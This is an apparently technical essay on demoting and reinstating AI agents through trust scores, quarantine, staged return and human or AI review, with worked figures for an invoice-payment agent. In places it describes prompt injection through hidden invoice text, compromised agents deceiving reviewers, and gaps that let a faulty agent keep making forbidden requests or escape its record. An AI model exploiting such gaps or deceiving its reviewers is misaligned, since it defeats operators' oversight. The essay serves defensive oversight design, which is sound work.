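Microsoft's behaviour monitor releases an agent from quarantine after 15 minutes by default, whether or not anyone has looked into the case. This suits problems that pass by themselves, such as a burst of calls from an invoice agent clearing a month-end backlog. But a timer gives no evidence about whether the cause is gone. If the agent was following instructions hidden in an email, it returns with the same model and prompt, and the email is probably still in its mailbox.

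Microsoft's coordination draft also resets the agent's counts of failures and denied requests at release. This keeps a sound agent from returning to quarantine at its next denial, but it also lets a faulty agent build up failures and denials from zero again. If an agent asks for a forbidden file once a minute, and the monitor quarantines it for 15 minutes at every tenth denial, it can make about 576 forbidden requests a day. Every quarantine lasts 15 minutes, even for repeat offenses. An operator could double the length each time and alert a person after the third.

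The toolkit's hypervisor has a separate quarantine, which lasts five minutes by default and applies to a single session. Microsoft's specification includes a function that processes expired quarantines, but it also lists "quarantine period exceeded" among the reasons for killing an agent. It doesn't specify when an agent should be released after its quarantine expires and when it should be killed.

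A circuit breaker adds a test to the timer. In Microsoft's tutorial on agent reliability, the breaker cuts an agent off after too many failures, then allows a trial operation after a waiting period. If the trial succeeds, the agent goes back to work. If it fails, perhaps because the order database is still down, the breaker cuts the agent off again after that one failure, while the behaviour monitor would wait for 20 more. But the trial only tests whether the operation works, so a payment to a thief would count as a success if it went through.

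### Recovery through good conduct

Under *AgentCap*'s default rule, three anomalies in a row leave a new agent at 0.274, which is 0.726 short of a full score. Each normal outcome closes 1 percent of the remaining gap. To return to 0.8, the score that the sample policy requires for payments, the agent has to shrink the gap to 0.2:

0.726 × 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.2

The smallest *n* that works is 129. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

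| Score after the fall | Normal outcomes to reach 0.3 | Normal outcomes to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (one anomaly) | – | 79 |
| 0.392 (two anomalies) | – | 111 |
| 0.274 (three anomalies) | 4 | 129 |
| 0 | 36 | 161 |

How far an agent's score falls makes little difference to how long it takes to recover. An agent with a score of zero needs only 32 more outcomes than one at 0.274, and an agent that produces a hundred outcomes a day could make up either deficit within two days. The recovery rate matters far more. The agent at 0.274 would need 26 outcomes at the fastest rate in the preprint's sweep and 258 at the slowest, though the sweep didn't measure recovery times.

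The 129 outcomes also have to be free of false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of a sound agent's outcomes, the chance of 129 clean ones in a row is about 27 percent. A false alarm after the hundredth would cut the score from 0.73 to 0.51, and the agent would then need another 89 clean outcomes.

#### Hysteresis in practice

Under AWS's rules, an agent moves up a tier only after its score has stayed at least 5 points above the new tier's floor for a full window of 50 actions. It moves down when its score falls below its current tier's floor. An agent therefore needs 76 to enter the Trusted tier but keeps it down to 71, and needs 96 to enter Autonomous but keeps it down to 91. This gap, called *hysteresis*, stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth.

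Suppose the invoice agent drops to 70 and then scores full marks on every action. Because the score covers the last 50 actions, the agent needs about ten actions to climb to 76 and 50 more to satisfy the window. If its later actions average a score of 80 instead, it needs about 80 actions in total.

A demoted agent whose scores average 73 never returns to the Trusted tier, although an agent already in that tier could stay there indefinitely with the same average. Two equally good agents can therefore hold different privileges because one had a bad week last year. This is a drawback of keeping tiers stable, and it affects agents of middling quality most. A reviewer who finds an agent stuck in this position should compare its recent work with that of agents still in the Trusted tier.

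The gap also makes human rejections matter more. An agent with a 30 percent rejection rate can still score 94, which is enough to stay Autonomous but not to regain that status after losing it. To regain it, the agent's rejection rate has to fall to 20 percent.

By contrast, when an agent breaks policy in more than 1 percent of its actions, the system mosiddi describes automatically restricts it "until it recovers". The post doesn't specify how far below 1 percent the violation rate must fall, over what period it is measured, or the minimum number of actions it must cover. If an agent can recover by dropping just below 1 percent, a single violation may restrict it again.

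Good conduct shows that the fault hasn't recurred in the agent's work since its demotion. Fifty clean actions are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent, and 129 clean actions with a rate of up to 2.3 percent. Clean actions are much weaker evidence about a fault with a rare trigger. If the invoice agent lost its privileges for obeying a forged invoice, and nobody sends another, it will build a perfect record without facing the situation it failed in.

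### When an isolated agent can't earn a better score

An isolated agent in *AgentCap* can't raise its score by behaving well, because the gate refuses all its requests. An agent at 0.274 would need only four normal outcomes to get back above the isolation threshold of 0.3, but it can't produce any. Each refusal also lowers its score further, so one more request takes it to 0.192 and another to 0.134.

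The preprint doesn't describe how isolation ends. Its policy language has rules for when a score falls below a threshold, but none for when it rises above one. The software may have a release function that the preprint leaves out. An operator should check for one before turning on the isolation rule, since a sound agent may need to be released after three false alarms.

Microsoft's toolkit can produce milder forms of the same trap. By default, the coordination draft blocks agents scoring below 500 from communicating through the trust bridge. An invoice agent at 450 can't hand work to the payments agent, even though it isn't in quarantine, so it loses one of its main ways to earn good marks.

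The sample program in Microsoft's monitoring tutorial updates an agent's score only after a tool call has run, and it stops before the call if the agent is quarantined or a policy denies the request. The tutorial also has a sample rule called "block-untrusted-writes". Despite its name, the rule denies every request from agents that score below 700, because its condition doesn't mention writes. If an operator used this rule with the sample program, a new agent at 500 would have every request denied and could never earn the 200 points it needs. Adding a condition that limits the rule to write operations would fix this.

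#### Scores that fall while an agent is idle

Under Microsoft's identity specification, an agent that receives no positive signals loses 2 points an hour by default, down to a minimum of 100. Each positive signal adds 5 points and restarts the timer. An invoice agent that finishes work at 6 p.m. on Friday with a score of 720 would be down to 596 by 8 a.m. on Monday. It would fail any handshake that requires 700 until it had earned 21 positive signals elsewhere.

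There is a reasonable case for letting an idle agent's trust score decay somewhat. After months without use, the agent may run on a different model and read from different systems, so its old record is weaker evidence. But that is a reason to be less certain about the agent, and lowering its score treats it as if it had behaved badly.

Decay is hardest to defend when the operator caused the inactivity. The specification makes no exception for agents in quarantine or under suspension. A 15-minute quarantine lowers an agent's score by only half a point, but an agent suspended at a score of 720 for a two-week investigation returns with a score of 100, even if the investigation clears it. It would then need 120 positive signals to reach 700. The operator can avoid this by pausing decay while an agent is isolated.

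Some software instead raises scores over time. *Actor Governance*, documentation from the vendor Rivaro, describes a setting, off by default, that adds half a point a day. An agent whose score fell to zero would need 100 days to reach 50. This gives an isolated agent a way to recover, but like a timer, it restores trust without any evidence about the fault.

### Trial work and staged return

When a demoted agent has no way to raise its score, the operator has to give it low-risk work that can count in its favour, and the scoring software has to accept the results. For this to work, AgentCap would need an exception to its ban on requests from isolated agents.

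**Trial tasks** have a known right answer and no outside effect. AWS mixes synthetic cases into a small share of live traffic and checks whether the agent calls the expected tools in the expected order. An operator could give a demoted invoice agent 60 forged invoices among several hundred ordinary ones, with a dummy payment tool. If the agent handles all 60 correctly, it probably fails on less than 5 percent of forgeries like these. Years of real invoices might not provide as much evidence. But the agent may recognise the test or learn to handle only these forgeries.

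**Simulated execution** lets the agent work on real requests while software intercepts its actions. Microsoft's shadow mode records whether each action would have succeeded, broken a policy or exceeded the agent's permissions, and returns an invented result. The tutorial's example simulates even reads, so the agent would never see a real invoice's text and couldn't be misled by it. A separate setting lets safe actions through. For the invoice agent, the operator should allow reads and simulate payments, then compare the proposed payments with those that staff made. The tutorial doesn't connect shadow results to the trust score, so the operator has to do that.

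**A small share of real traffic** tests what a simulation can't, such as how the bank's system responds. Microsoft's package *Agent SRE* lists stages of 5, 25 and 100 percent after the shadow stage. In the monitoring tutorial's sample plan, the 5 percent stage lasts half an hour. That is plenty for a service with thousands of requests a minute. But an invoice agent that normally handles a hundred invoices in an eight-hour day would receive, on average, only a third of an invoice in that time. It would need 26 working days at 5 percent to complete 129. The operator should therefore end each stage after a set number of outcomes, not a set time.

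**Staged return** restores one capability at a time. The invoice agent might first read invoices, then match them to orders, then draft payments for a person to approve, and finally make small payments itself. The capability involved in the fault should come back last, and only if evidence from that kind of work supports restoring it.

Existing designs provide some of the mechanisms needed to restore privileges in stages. In Microsoft's coordination draft, a grant can name particular resources and an expiry date, so the wholesaler could let the agent pay three long-standing suppliers until Friday. But the draft specifies no way to take a capability off the deny list, and a denied capability overrides any new grant. An operator who used the list to demote the agent would have to write the removal step. *AgentCap*'s payment tokens would suit a cautious return well, since each covers a single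 call and expires after 30 seconds.

### Repair and retest

Testing a repair can give direct evidence about the cause if the test reproduces the failure. If the invoice agent obeyed text hidden in an invoice, staff should run that invoice through the old version until it fails again, then through the repaired version. If the old version doesn't fail, the repaired version's pass isn't evidence that the repair worked.

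Passing the test once isn't enough, because a language model may respond differently each time. Suppose the old version obeys the hidden text in one run out of four. An unrepaired agent would pass a single test 75 percent of the time. Requiring 11 passes in a row reduces that chance to below 5 percent. Staff should also vary the wording of the hidden text, since a new line in the agent's prompt may block only the original sentence.

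AWS's audit records preserve the agent's reasoning, the tool it chose and the input it prepared, which gives staff most of what they need to rebuild the case. However, the model's provider could update the model without changing its name. The agent's configuration would then stay the same, so AWS's automatic retests would not run.

Restoring the last stable version, as AWS does after a safety demotion, is a sensible emergency measure if a recent change caused the fault. It doesn't help if the stable version has the same weakness. If the older version is sound, it still has to regain the privileges that were lost because of the newer one.

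### Reinstatement by a person

A person can check evidence that the scoring software never receives, for example by calling the supplier to ask about its bank details. The quality of their decision depends on how well they investigate, and the designs do little to ensure that they investigate at all.

In Microsoft's identity specification, an operator can reactivate a suspended agent with one command. If the recorded reason for the suspension contains the word "security", the command also needs an override flag. The safeguard therefore depends on how somebody worded the reason. Microsoft's monitoring tutorial gives the example reason "Under investigation for data exfiltration", which wouldn't require the flag even though data theft is a security matter. A fixed list of reasons would be safer than searching free text.

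The specification is less clear about revocation. One section forbids anyone from reactivating an agent whose status is "revoked", but another describes temporary revocations that end automatically and a command that removes a revocation early. An agent's status and its entry on a revocation list may be separate records, but the specification doesn't explain how they interact. Removing the list entry might leave the agent's status at "revoked" permanently. Its owner would then have to register the repaired agent under a new identity, with the default score of 500.

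*Trust System*, part of the ACGP protocol documentation, shows an administrator resetting an agent's score to 0.7 after an investigation, but recommends starting new agents at 0.5 to 0.6. The reset is defensible if the investigation found a false alarm, though restoring the old score would be fairer. If the investigation confirmed the fault, an agent with a proven failure would return with a higher score than a new agent with no record.

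Restoring the score may not restore the agent's access. If the payments agent revoked its trust in the invoice agent, it still has the invoice agent's score recorded as zero. Under the coordination draft, the payments agent refuses tool calls from a peer it doesn't trust and doesn't start a new handshake in response. Revoked credentials also stay invalid. Whoever reinstates the invoice agent should therefore issue it new credentials and have its partners verify it again.

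### Does the old score belong to the repaired agent?

Suppose the wholesaler replaces the model that acted on the forged invoice. The agent has the same name, owner and tools, but the part that failed is gone. Keeping the old score penalizes the new model for the old one's mistake, but resetting it lets any owner escape a bad record by changing the agent, a form of whitewashing that doesn't require a new name.

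Most designs don't address the problem, because they attach the score to an identity. Hood's draft carries the score alongside the agent's identity, and Microsoft's identity record has no field for the version of the model, prompt or tools. An agent keeps its identifier when it changes its cryptographic keys, which by default are due for replacement after 24 hours. It would also keep its identifier and score if its owner replaced the model, prompt and tools. A less careful new version would therefore inherit the old version's good record.

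#### Keep the score but lower the confidence

A scorer that counts passes and failures, as Nipu and colleagues do, can shrink both counts after a change. Suppose an agent has 900 passes and 100 failures, and the scorer keeps a tenth of each. The score is still 0.9, but the margin of error grows from about two percentage points to about six, and each new result has roughly ten times as much influence. An operator who bases permissions on the score minus its margin of error would restrict the agent a little until it had built up enough new passes.

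A repaired agent also recovers sooner if the scorer shrinks its old record. An agent with 30 passes and 70 failures needs 250 clean results in a row to raise its score from 0.3 to 0.8. If the scorer keeps a tenth of each count, leaving 3 passes and 7 failures, the agent needs only 25. This is better than a reset because no privileges come back automatically.

Owners could still abuse this method by making trivial edits, each of which would shrink the record again. The scorer should therefore apply the discount to a bad record only after the new version passes a test that the old one failed. The method also doesn't work with AgentCap's rule, which stores a single number instead of two counts.

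#### Give each version its own record

The scorer can instead label every outcome with the versions of the model, prompt and tools that produced it. Staff can then see whether failures began with a particular change. A new version starts with little evidence beyond its test results. This is the most accurate method when versions differ a lot.

Scoring each version separately works less well when versions change often. If the wholesaler edits the prompt every week, each version handles about 500 invoices. Even with no failures, that record is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.6 percent. The scorer probably shouldn't discard everything learned from the previous version after a small edit, so it could pool the records of versions that behave alike on the same tests.

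#### Attach part of the record to the owner

Sometimes the owner is at fault. A firm that repeatedly gives its agents more access than they need, ignores warnings or registers replacements for demoted agents will probably do the same with its next agent. Microsoft's registry can already list all the agents under one sponsor's email address, so a scorer could take the owner's history into account.

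The toolkit's trust ceiling could carry a demoted agent's limits over to its replacement. If an owner withdraws an agent with a trust score of 450 and registers a new one, the new agent would start with a ceiling of 450, which an operator could lift after a successful retest. The owner would gain nothing by switching identities but could still regain privileges by fixing the problem.

The scorer has to be selective about which demotions it counts against the owner. An attack that fools every agent on a popular model is weak evidence about any one firm. Large firms will also have more demotions than small ones, so rates are fairer than totals. The owner's record is better tied to a verified organisation than to an email address. The specification requires only that the address contain an "@", and it treats verification of the sponsor as optional, so a dishonest owner could enter a different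 one. An honest employee might also change jobs and leave the record behind.

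## When should software decide, and when a human?

An operator that uses trust scores has four decisions to assign: where to set the thresholds, when to demote an agent, how long to keep it demoted, and whether to restore it. These decisions differ in urgency and in how much harm a mistake would do, so there's no reason to give all four to the same decision-maker.

People should set the thresholds. A threshold reflects how much lost work the wholesaler will accept to prevent a theft, which can't be determined from logs of the agent's conduct. The decision is also rarely urgent. Microsoft already treats changes to the hypervisor's configuration as Ring 0 operations, which need a human witness. Software can replay old records against a proposed threshold, but a person still has to choose between the results.

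Thresholds need a review date too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of plain-language rules that people write for agents, cites earlier research which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. AWS's security guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends adjusting risk thresholds when reviewers show signs of fatigue. That may be necessary, but relaxing a threshold because reviewers are tired doesn't make the agents any safer.

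### Three ways to divide the other decisions

**Full automation** lets software both remove an agent's privileges and restore them. Zagarella's rule, for example, tightens after one failure and relaxes after sustained success. A sound agent can regain its privileges at any hour without waiting for a person, and someone can check each decision later in the log. This suits an agent whose mistakes are small and easy to reverse, such as filing invoices in the wrong folder. It's a poor choice for rare, serious faults, because a run of ordinary successes doesn't test for them. Zagarella also warns that an attacker who can insert false passes into the record can get the agent's privileges restored sooner.

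Under **automatic demotion with human restoration**, software removes an agent's privileges and a person decides whether to return them, because removal is more urgent. A wholesaler's invoice agent that handles 100 invoices in an eight-hour day would process about four in the 20 minutes a person might need to review its case. If all four were forgeries for €4,800 each, the wholesaler would lose €19,200 before the person decided. Once the agent can no longer make payments, the wholesaler would lose only the agent's work if the reviewer wrongly kept it demoted, so the reviewer has time to call the supplier.

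**Human approval for both removing and restoring privileges** works best when removing an agent could do as much harm as leaving it in place, and software can hold the suspicious action until a person decides. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, gives the example of an agent about to move a patient to the next cycle of chemotherapy. Software suspends the step and sends it to the patient's oncologist, who can approve it with limits on the timing. Without the hold, a bad agent keeps all its privileges until somebody answers the alert.

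| | Full automation | Automatic demotion, human restoration | Human approval of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop a bad agent | Seconds | Seconds | Minutes to days, unless software holds the action |
| Mistakes it suits | Small and reversible | Large or irreversible | Large, whether the agent acts or stops |
| Cost of a false demotion | Lost work until the score recovers | Lost work until somebody reads the case | Low if reviewers catch the false alarm first |
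| Chance that a bad agent returns | High if its fault is rare | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |

### What current designs leave to people

In Microsoft's hypervisor, software handles demotions based on the score, while people can quarantine or kill an agent by hand. For Ring 0 operations, the specification sets no time limit for the human witness and doesn't list what the witness should see.

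Microsoft's tutorials are more specific about approving single actions. In *Approval Workflows*, a request to transfer funds goes into a queue, and the software denies it if nobody responds within 300 seconds. The operator can also require several reviewers to agree. *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows* adds named groups of approvers for each rule. There, requests are also denied if the approval software fails or the operator never set it up.

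The second tutorial also logs the approver's name and reason, but it records whatever name the approval function returns. In the first code sample, the function approves a $5,000 transfer without asking anyone and gives the approver as "treasury-ops@company.com". An auditor reading that log would think someone in the treasury department had approved the transfer. A production system should take the name from the reviewer's login.

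AWS gives people an indirect role in demotion, because their rejections of an agent's proposals cap its safety score (at 70 if they reject 30 percent). Many small judgements can therefore lower the score without anyone having to decide to demote the agent.

fuseraft-cli, a command-line tool built on Microsoft's toolkit, leaves even more to people. If an agent fails three times in a row to hand its work on correctly, the software stops the session and saves its state so that a person can find the cause and resume it. The trust score is a number that somebody writes in the configuration, 0.7 by default, and the documentation describes no way for the agent's conduct to change it.

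Sato's draft has the most detailed rules for reaching a person. The software contacts people on a list in order, moving to the next if one can't be reached, and blocks all changes while it waits. A reviewer can approve the action, approve it with constraints, redirect the agent, defer the decision or end the session. The draft also includes a form of approval that involves a payment. Approval with constraints would work well for restoring privileges, since a reviewer could let an agent make payments again with a low cap.

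### How well do people review agents' actions?

Most of the measured evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

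The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 percent. People caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the experiment. Still, these flaws probably don't explain a gap this large.

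Anthropic's data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

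Other studies suggest why approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when rushed. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust.

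This weakens AWS's use of rejections. Its one example suggests that each percentage point of rejections lowers the cap by one point. If so, a 3 percent rejection rate sets the cap at 97, which has almost no effect. Even if every action an agent proposed were as dangerous as Anthropic's planted commands, and reviewers caught 13.6 percent of them, the cap would still be 86. A low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, though a high one is a good reason to investigate it.

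None of these studies tested decisions to restore an agent's privileges. People may take more care over those decisions, since they are rarer and more important than routine prompts. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't show that they are better at finding danger in plans.

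Sato suggests forcing tired reviewers to rest. In an invented example, a reviewer receives 47 requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the time per decision has fallen from 45 seconds to under three seconds, so the software blocks the reviewer from approving more for 30 minutes. If an operator combined this with Microsoft's five-minute limit, about 13 requests would expire during the rest unless another reviewer took them. Forced rest therefore requires a second reviewer, and sending people fewer requests would help more.

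An operator can test its reviewers by occasionally adding a case with a known answer to the queue. Reviewers then also see apparent threats more often, which may help them stay alert.

### Where "demote automatically, restore by hand" fails

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, each agent is wrongly demoted once a month, and each case takes 20 minutes to review. Staff who work only on weekdays would face about 46 cases a day, or a little over 15 hours of work. Two full-time reviewers could just keep up if they did nothing else and had no justified demotions to review.

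Now suppose the operator hires only one reviewer, who clears 24 cases per working day, or about 17 a day averaged over the week. The backlog grows until enough agents are demoted that the rest produce only 17 new cases a day. At one false demotion per agent every 30 days, that leaves about 514 agents working and 486 waiting for review. Each demoted agent waits about four weeks under a restriction that the operator meant to last a day, although nobody decided to extend it.

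The reviewer could clear the backlog by restoring every agent without reading its case. If ten agents a month are really compromised, this would be the right decision 99 percent of the time, but it would also restore all ten compromised agents. A reviewer who detected compromised agents as rarely as Anthropic's testers detected dangerous commands would restore about nine of the ten.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar limit in human organisations, called the *span of control*, which is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that operators need to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. That number depends partly on how many cases software can settle first.

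Software can sometimes verify that whatever caused an agent to lose its privileges has been fixed. If the invoice agent lost its privileges because the order database was offline, the software can restore them once the database is back, provided nothing else counted against the agent. If checks like this settled 70 percent of the cases, people would have ten cases a day left to review, which would take a little over three hours.

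Staff should also review a cause only once when it led to many demotions. If a faulty detector demotes all 1,000 agents, reading their cases separately would take 333 hours. Staff can instead confirm the fault in the detector and restore every agent that had no other alarm.

#### When demotion does the damage

More reviewers won't help if the harm comes from the demotion itself. Suppose the wholesaler has another agent that controls the temperature in its cold store. A false alarm at 2 a.m. moves the agent to a read-only tier, where it can detect a rise in temperature but can't turn up the cooling. By the time the reviewer arrives at eight, the stock may already have spoiled.

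Microsoft's default of denying unanswered requests has the same weakness, because it is safe only when doing nothing is safe. Operators can change the default to approval, which Microsoft suggests for "less critical actions", but the case for approval is stronger in a critical service, where a delay can do serious harm. Tomašev and colleagues recommend immediate termination or human escalation after a failure in an irreversible, high-criticality task. Those two responses aren't interchangeable in the cold store, where termination could cause the irreversible loss.

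Approving every request is unsafe if the agent may be compromised, so the wholesaler should choose a fallback in advance, such as a simple thermostat that takes over when the agent loses its privileges. Automatic demotion is then safe again. Until a fallback has been tested, software should restrict only the suspicious action, such as a command to switch off the cooling, and call a person who can decide within minutes.

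### What should a reviewer see?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies how the information on an approval screen affects decisions. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the tool is allowed, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

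Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
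| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, but the plausible range is from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

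Some current tools give reviewers less information than the first screen does. Microsoft's sample message to an outside approval service contains the rule, the policy, the type of action, the approvers and the time. It has no amount, payee or reason, and the agent field contains only an asterisk, so a reviewer would learn little more than that some agent wants to make a transfer.

AWS recommends that each review request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of what the agent has done. To decide whether to restore the invoice agent, a reviewer needs somewhat different information:

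- the events that triggered the demotion, with the raw log entries and the score before and after each one
- what has changed since, including the agent's model, prompt and tools, the detector and the policy
- the results of any test in which the old version failed and the new one passed
- the exact privileges that the agent would get back
- earlier demotions, and who restored the agent each time

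The operator has to save this evidence before it disappears. fuseraft-cli keeps its log in memory and doesn't automatically write it to disk, so anyone investigating after the session may have little to read. AWS advises storing the full context before notifying the reviewer.

Reviewers should be more cautious about the agent's own reasoning than AWS's list suggests. It can reveal a misunderstanding, but a compromised agent may give a convincing false account. Hossain and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which people rarely noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them. Their own system records what the agent did and never relies on the agent's account of it. A reviewer should therefore read the record first, then check the agent's reasoning against it.

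Summaries carry a similar risk. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confidently worded but wrong summary could lead reviewers to defer to the software, and they haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice the error. They also cite research in which a display that helped people find errors faster also increased their false confidence. An operator could ask reviewers to record a first judgement from the raw events before showing them the score and the software's recommendation.

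### Reviewers with something to gain

A well-informed reviewer can still have a reason to make the wrong decision. Isolating the invoice agent pays off when the chance that it is compromised is above 4 percent, but only for someone who bears both the cost of its lost work, *C*, and the cost of a theft, *H*. But each party may bear only one of these costs.

**The owner** wants the agent back at work. If the operator refunds any theft, *H* is zero for the owner, so the owner gains by restoring the agent no matter how likely it is to be compromised.

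**The operator** may have the opposite incentive. If it has to refund thefts but loses nothing while the agent is idle, *C* is zero, and any suspicion is enough reason for it to keep the agent demoted. When the operator also owns the agent, it bears both costs, so this conflict mostly disappears.

**The scorer** may have to judge its own mistake. If it admits that a detector was wrong about one agent, it could also have to admit that the detector was wrong about hundreds of others, and it might lose customers.

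All three still have useful evidence. The owner can check a supplier's bank details, the operator has the access logs, and the scorer can explain which events lowered the score. They should give that evidence to a reviewer who doesn't profit from either result. In a large firm, this could be someone from another department whose pay and targets don't depend on the agent. A small firm may need an outside reviewer.

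Requiring more approvals doesn't remove a conflict of interest. If two of three reviewers can decide, the operator and the scorer can outvote the owner. A better rule requires the independent reviewer's consent to restore dangerous privileges. Adding reviewers doesn't fix inattention either. If two people each independently catch 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, and both must approve, together they catch about 25 percent.

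Sato's draft includes a "Human Readiness Score", meant to reflect whether a reviewer can make an informed, timely decision without a conflict of interest. Software can measure how quickly a reviewer clicks, but that doesn't show whether the reviewer's bonus depends on the agent, so reviewers should declare such interests before they receive cases.

### AI reviewers and panels

An AI reviewer could clear the 33 daily cases in minutes without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack the classifier for two weeks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

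Anthropic commissioned a further test from Trajectory Labs, which attacked the agents with hidden instructions. No attack succeeded against the newest Claude models with the classifier on, but only 0.09 percent succeeded with it off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The test is better evidence for the AI reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, a competing product. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with automatic review.

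AI reviewers do worse when it's unclear what the user allowed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded what the user allowed when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. Cases about restoring an agent's privileges are often ambiguous too. For example, an unusual payment may be theft, or it may be going to a new supplier that nobody has added to the records.

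Hidden text in an invoice can also mislead the AI reviewer investigating it. AWS therefore advises against relying on a language model to classify risk if the model sees the same untrusted content as the request. Fixed rules should determine the final decision, with the model's assessment as an optional input. For the invoice agent, the rule that checks account numbers against the supplier's file could also block the return of payment privileges until any mismatch is explained.

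#### Does a panel help?

A panel of AI reviewers helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 percent of bad agents, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the panel misses 2.8 percent. If 5 percent of bad agents fool all three and the remaining mistakes are independent, it misses 5.8 percent. Three copies of one model with the same prompt and evidence may do little better than one.

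Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents that are too similar are more likely to fail together. An operator can reduce this risk by using models from different companies and giving them different evidence. For example, one reviewer could check the payment records without reading the invoice, and another could examine changes to the agent's prompt.

People and software can also make the same mistakes. Anthropic's classifier allowed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If human and software errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. If a person had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

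An operator should therefore use AI reviewers to sort cases, assemble the evidence and flag reasons for caution, and save people's time for a small number of important restorations. If the fault could lead to an irreversible loss, an AI reviewer's approval shouldn't be enough to restore the agent's privileges.

### Who decides, and by when?

Every decision needs a deadline and a default outcome, or else the result can depend on whether someone missed a message. AWS warns against approval systems that leave agents waiting indefinitely when no reviewer is available. It recommends sending overdue cases to a second reviewer, then falling back to a safe action, usually blocking the operation.

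If nobody answers by the deadline, a demoted agent's privileges should be restored or blocked according to their risk. Blocking everything until someone answers would recreate the backlog, and restoring everything would let a bad agent regain its privileges just by waiting. The invoice agent, for example, can go back to matching invoices under supervision, while its payment privileges stay blocked and staff make the payments. If the agent may be leaking data, even its read access should stay blocked until a person decides.

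The table applies this to the wholesaler. The time limits are suggestions, and an operator should adjust them based on the cost of an hour without the agent.

| Decision | Who takes it | Time limit | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set or change a threshold | Named staff, after testing it on old records | Review every six months and after any mass demotion | The old threshold stays, and a manager gets a reminder |
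| Approve a suspicious payment | A person with access to the supplier's file | One hour | Software refuses the payment |
| Demote an ordinary agent | Software | Seconds | The demotion takes effect |
| Demote an agent that runs a critical service | Software if a tested fallback exists, otherwise the person on call | Seconds with a fallback, 15 minutes without | The next person on call gets the case, and the suspicious action stays blocked |
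| Keep an agent demoted | A reviewer independent of the owner and scorer | One working day, then one more for a second reviewer | Low-risk work resumes under supervision, unless the agent may be leaking data |
| Restore low-risk privileges | Software, after a test of the original fault | As soon as the agent passes | The agent stays supervised, and a person gets the case after a week |
| Restore payments or other irreversible actions | The independent reviewer, with evidence from the owner, operator and scorer | Two working days | The privileges stay blocked, staff do the work, and a senior manager gets the case |

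## What can an agent's owner do about a wrong score?

If the wholesaler runs its own platform and scores its own agents, it can correct a wrong score internally. Someone in accounts calls IT, where someone reads the log and corrects the entry. The company bears the cost of both an idle agent and a theft, so it has good reason to get the score right.

A score that many organisations use is harder to correct. Suppose the invoice agent deals with 30 outside services, and any scorer has a 1 percent chance of wrongly demoting it in a given month. If each service keeps its own score, the agent will lose three or more services in the same month only about once in 300 months. If all 30 rely on one scorer, it will lose all of them about once in 100 months. The average loss is the same, but with a shared score the wholesaler has no unaffected service to turn to. It may also have no contract with the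 scorer, and each service can truthfully reply that it only applied the number it received.

### How far does the comparison with credit bureaus hold?

In June 2026, Hood added a comparison with credit bureaus to the AGTP trust draft. For decades, bureaus have collected evidence about people from many sources, applied their own formulas and supplied the scores to lenders. Hood invites bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to score agents, and says they could contribute their procedures for disputes and corrections, among other things.

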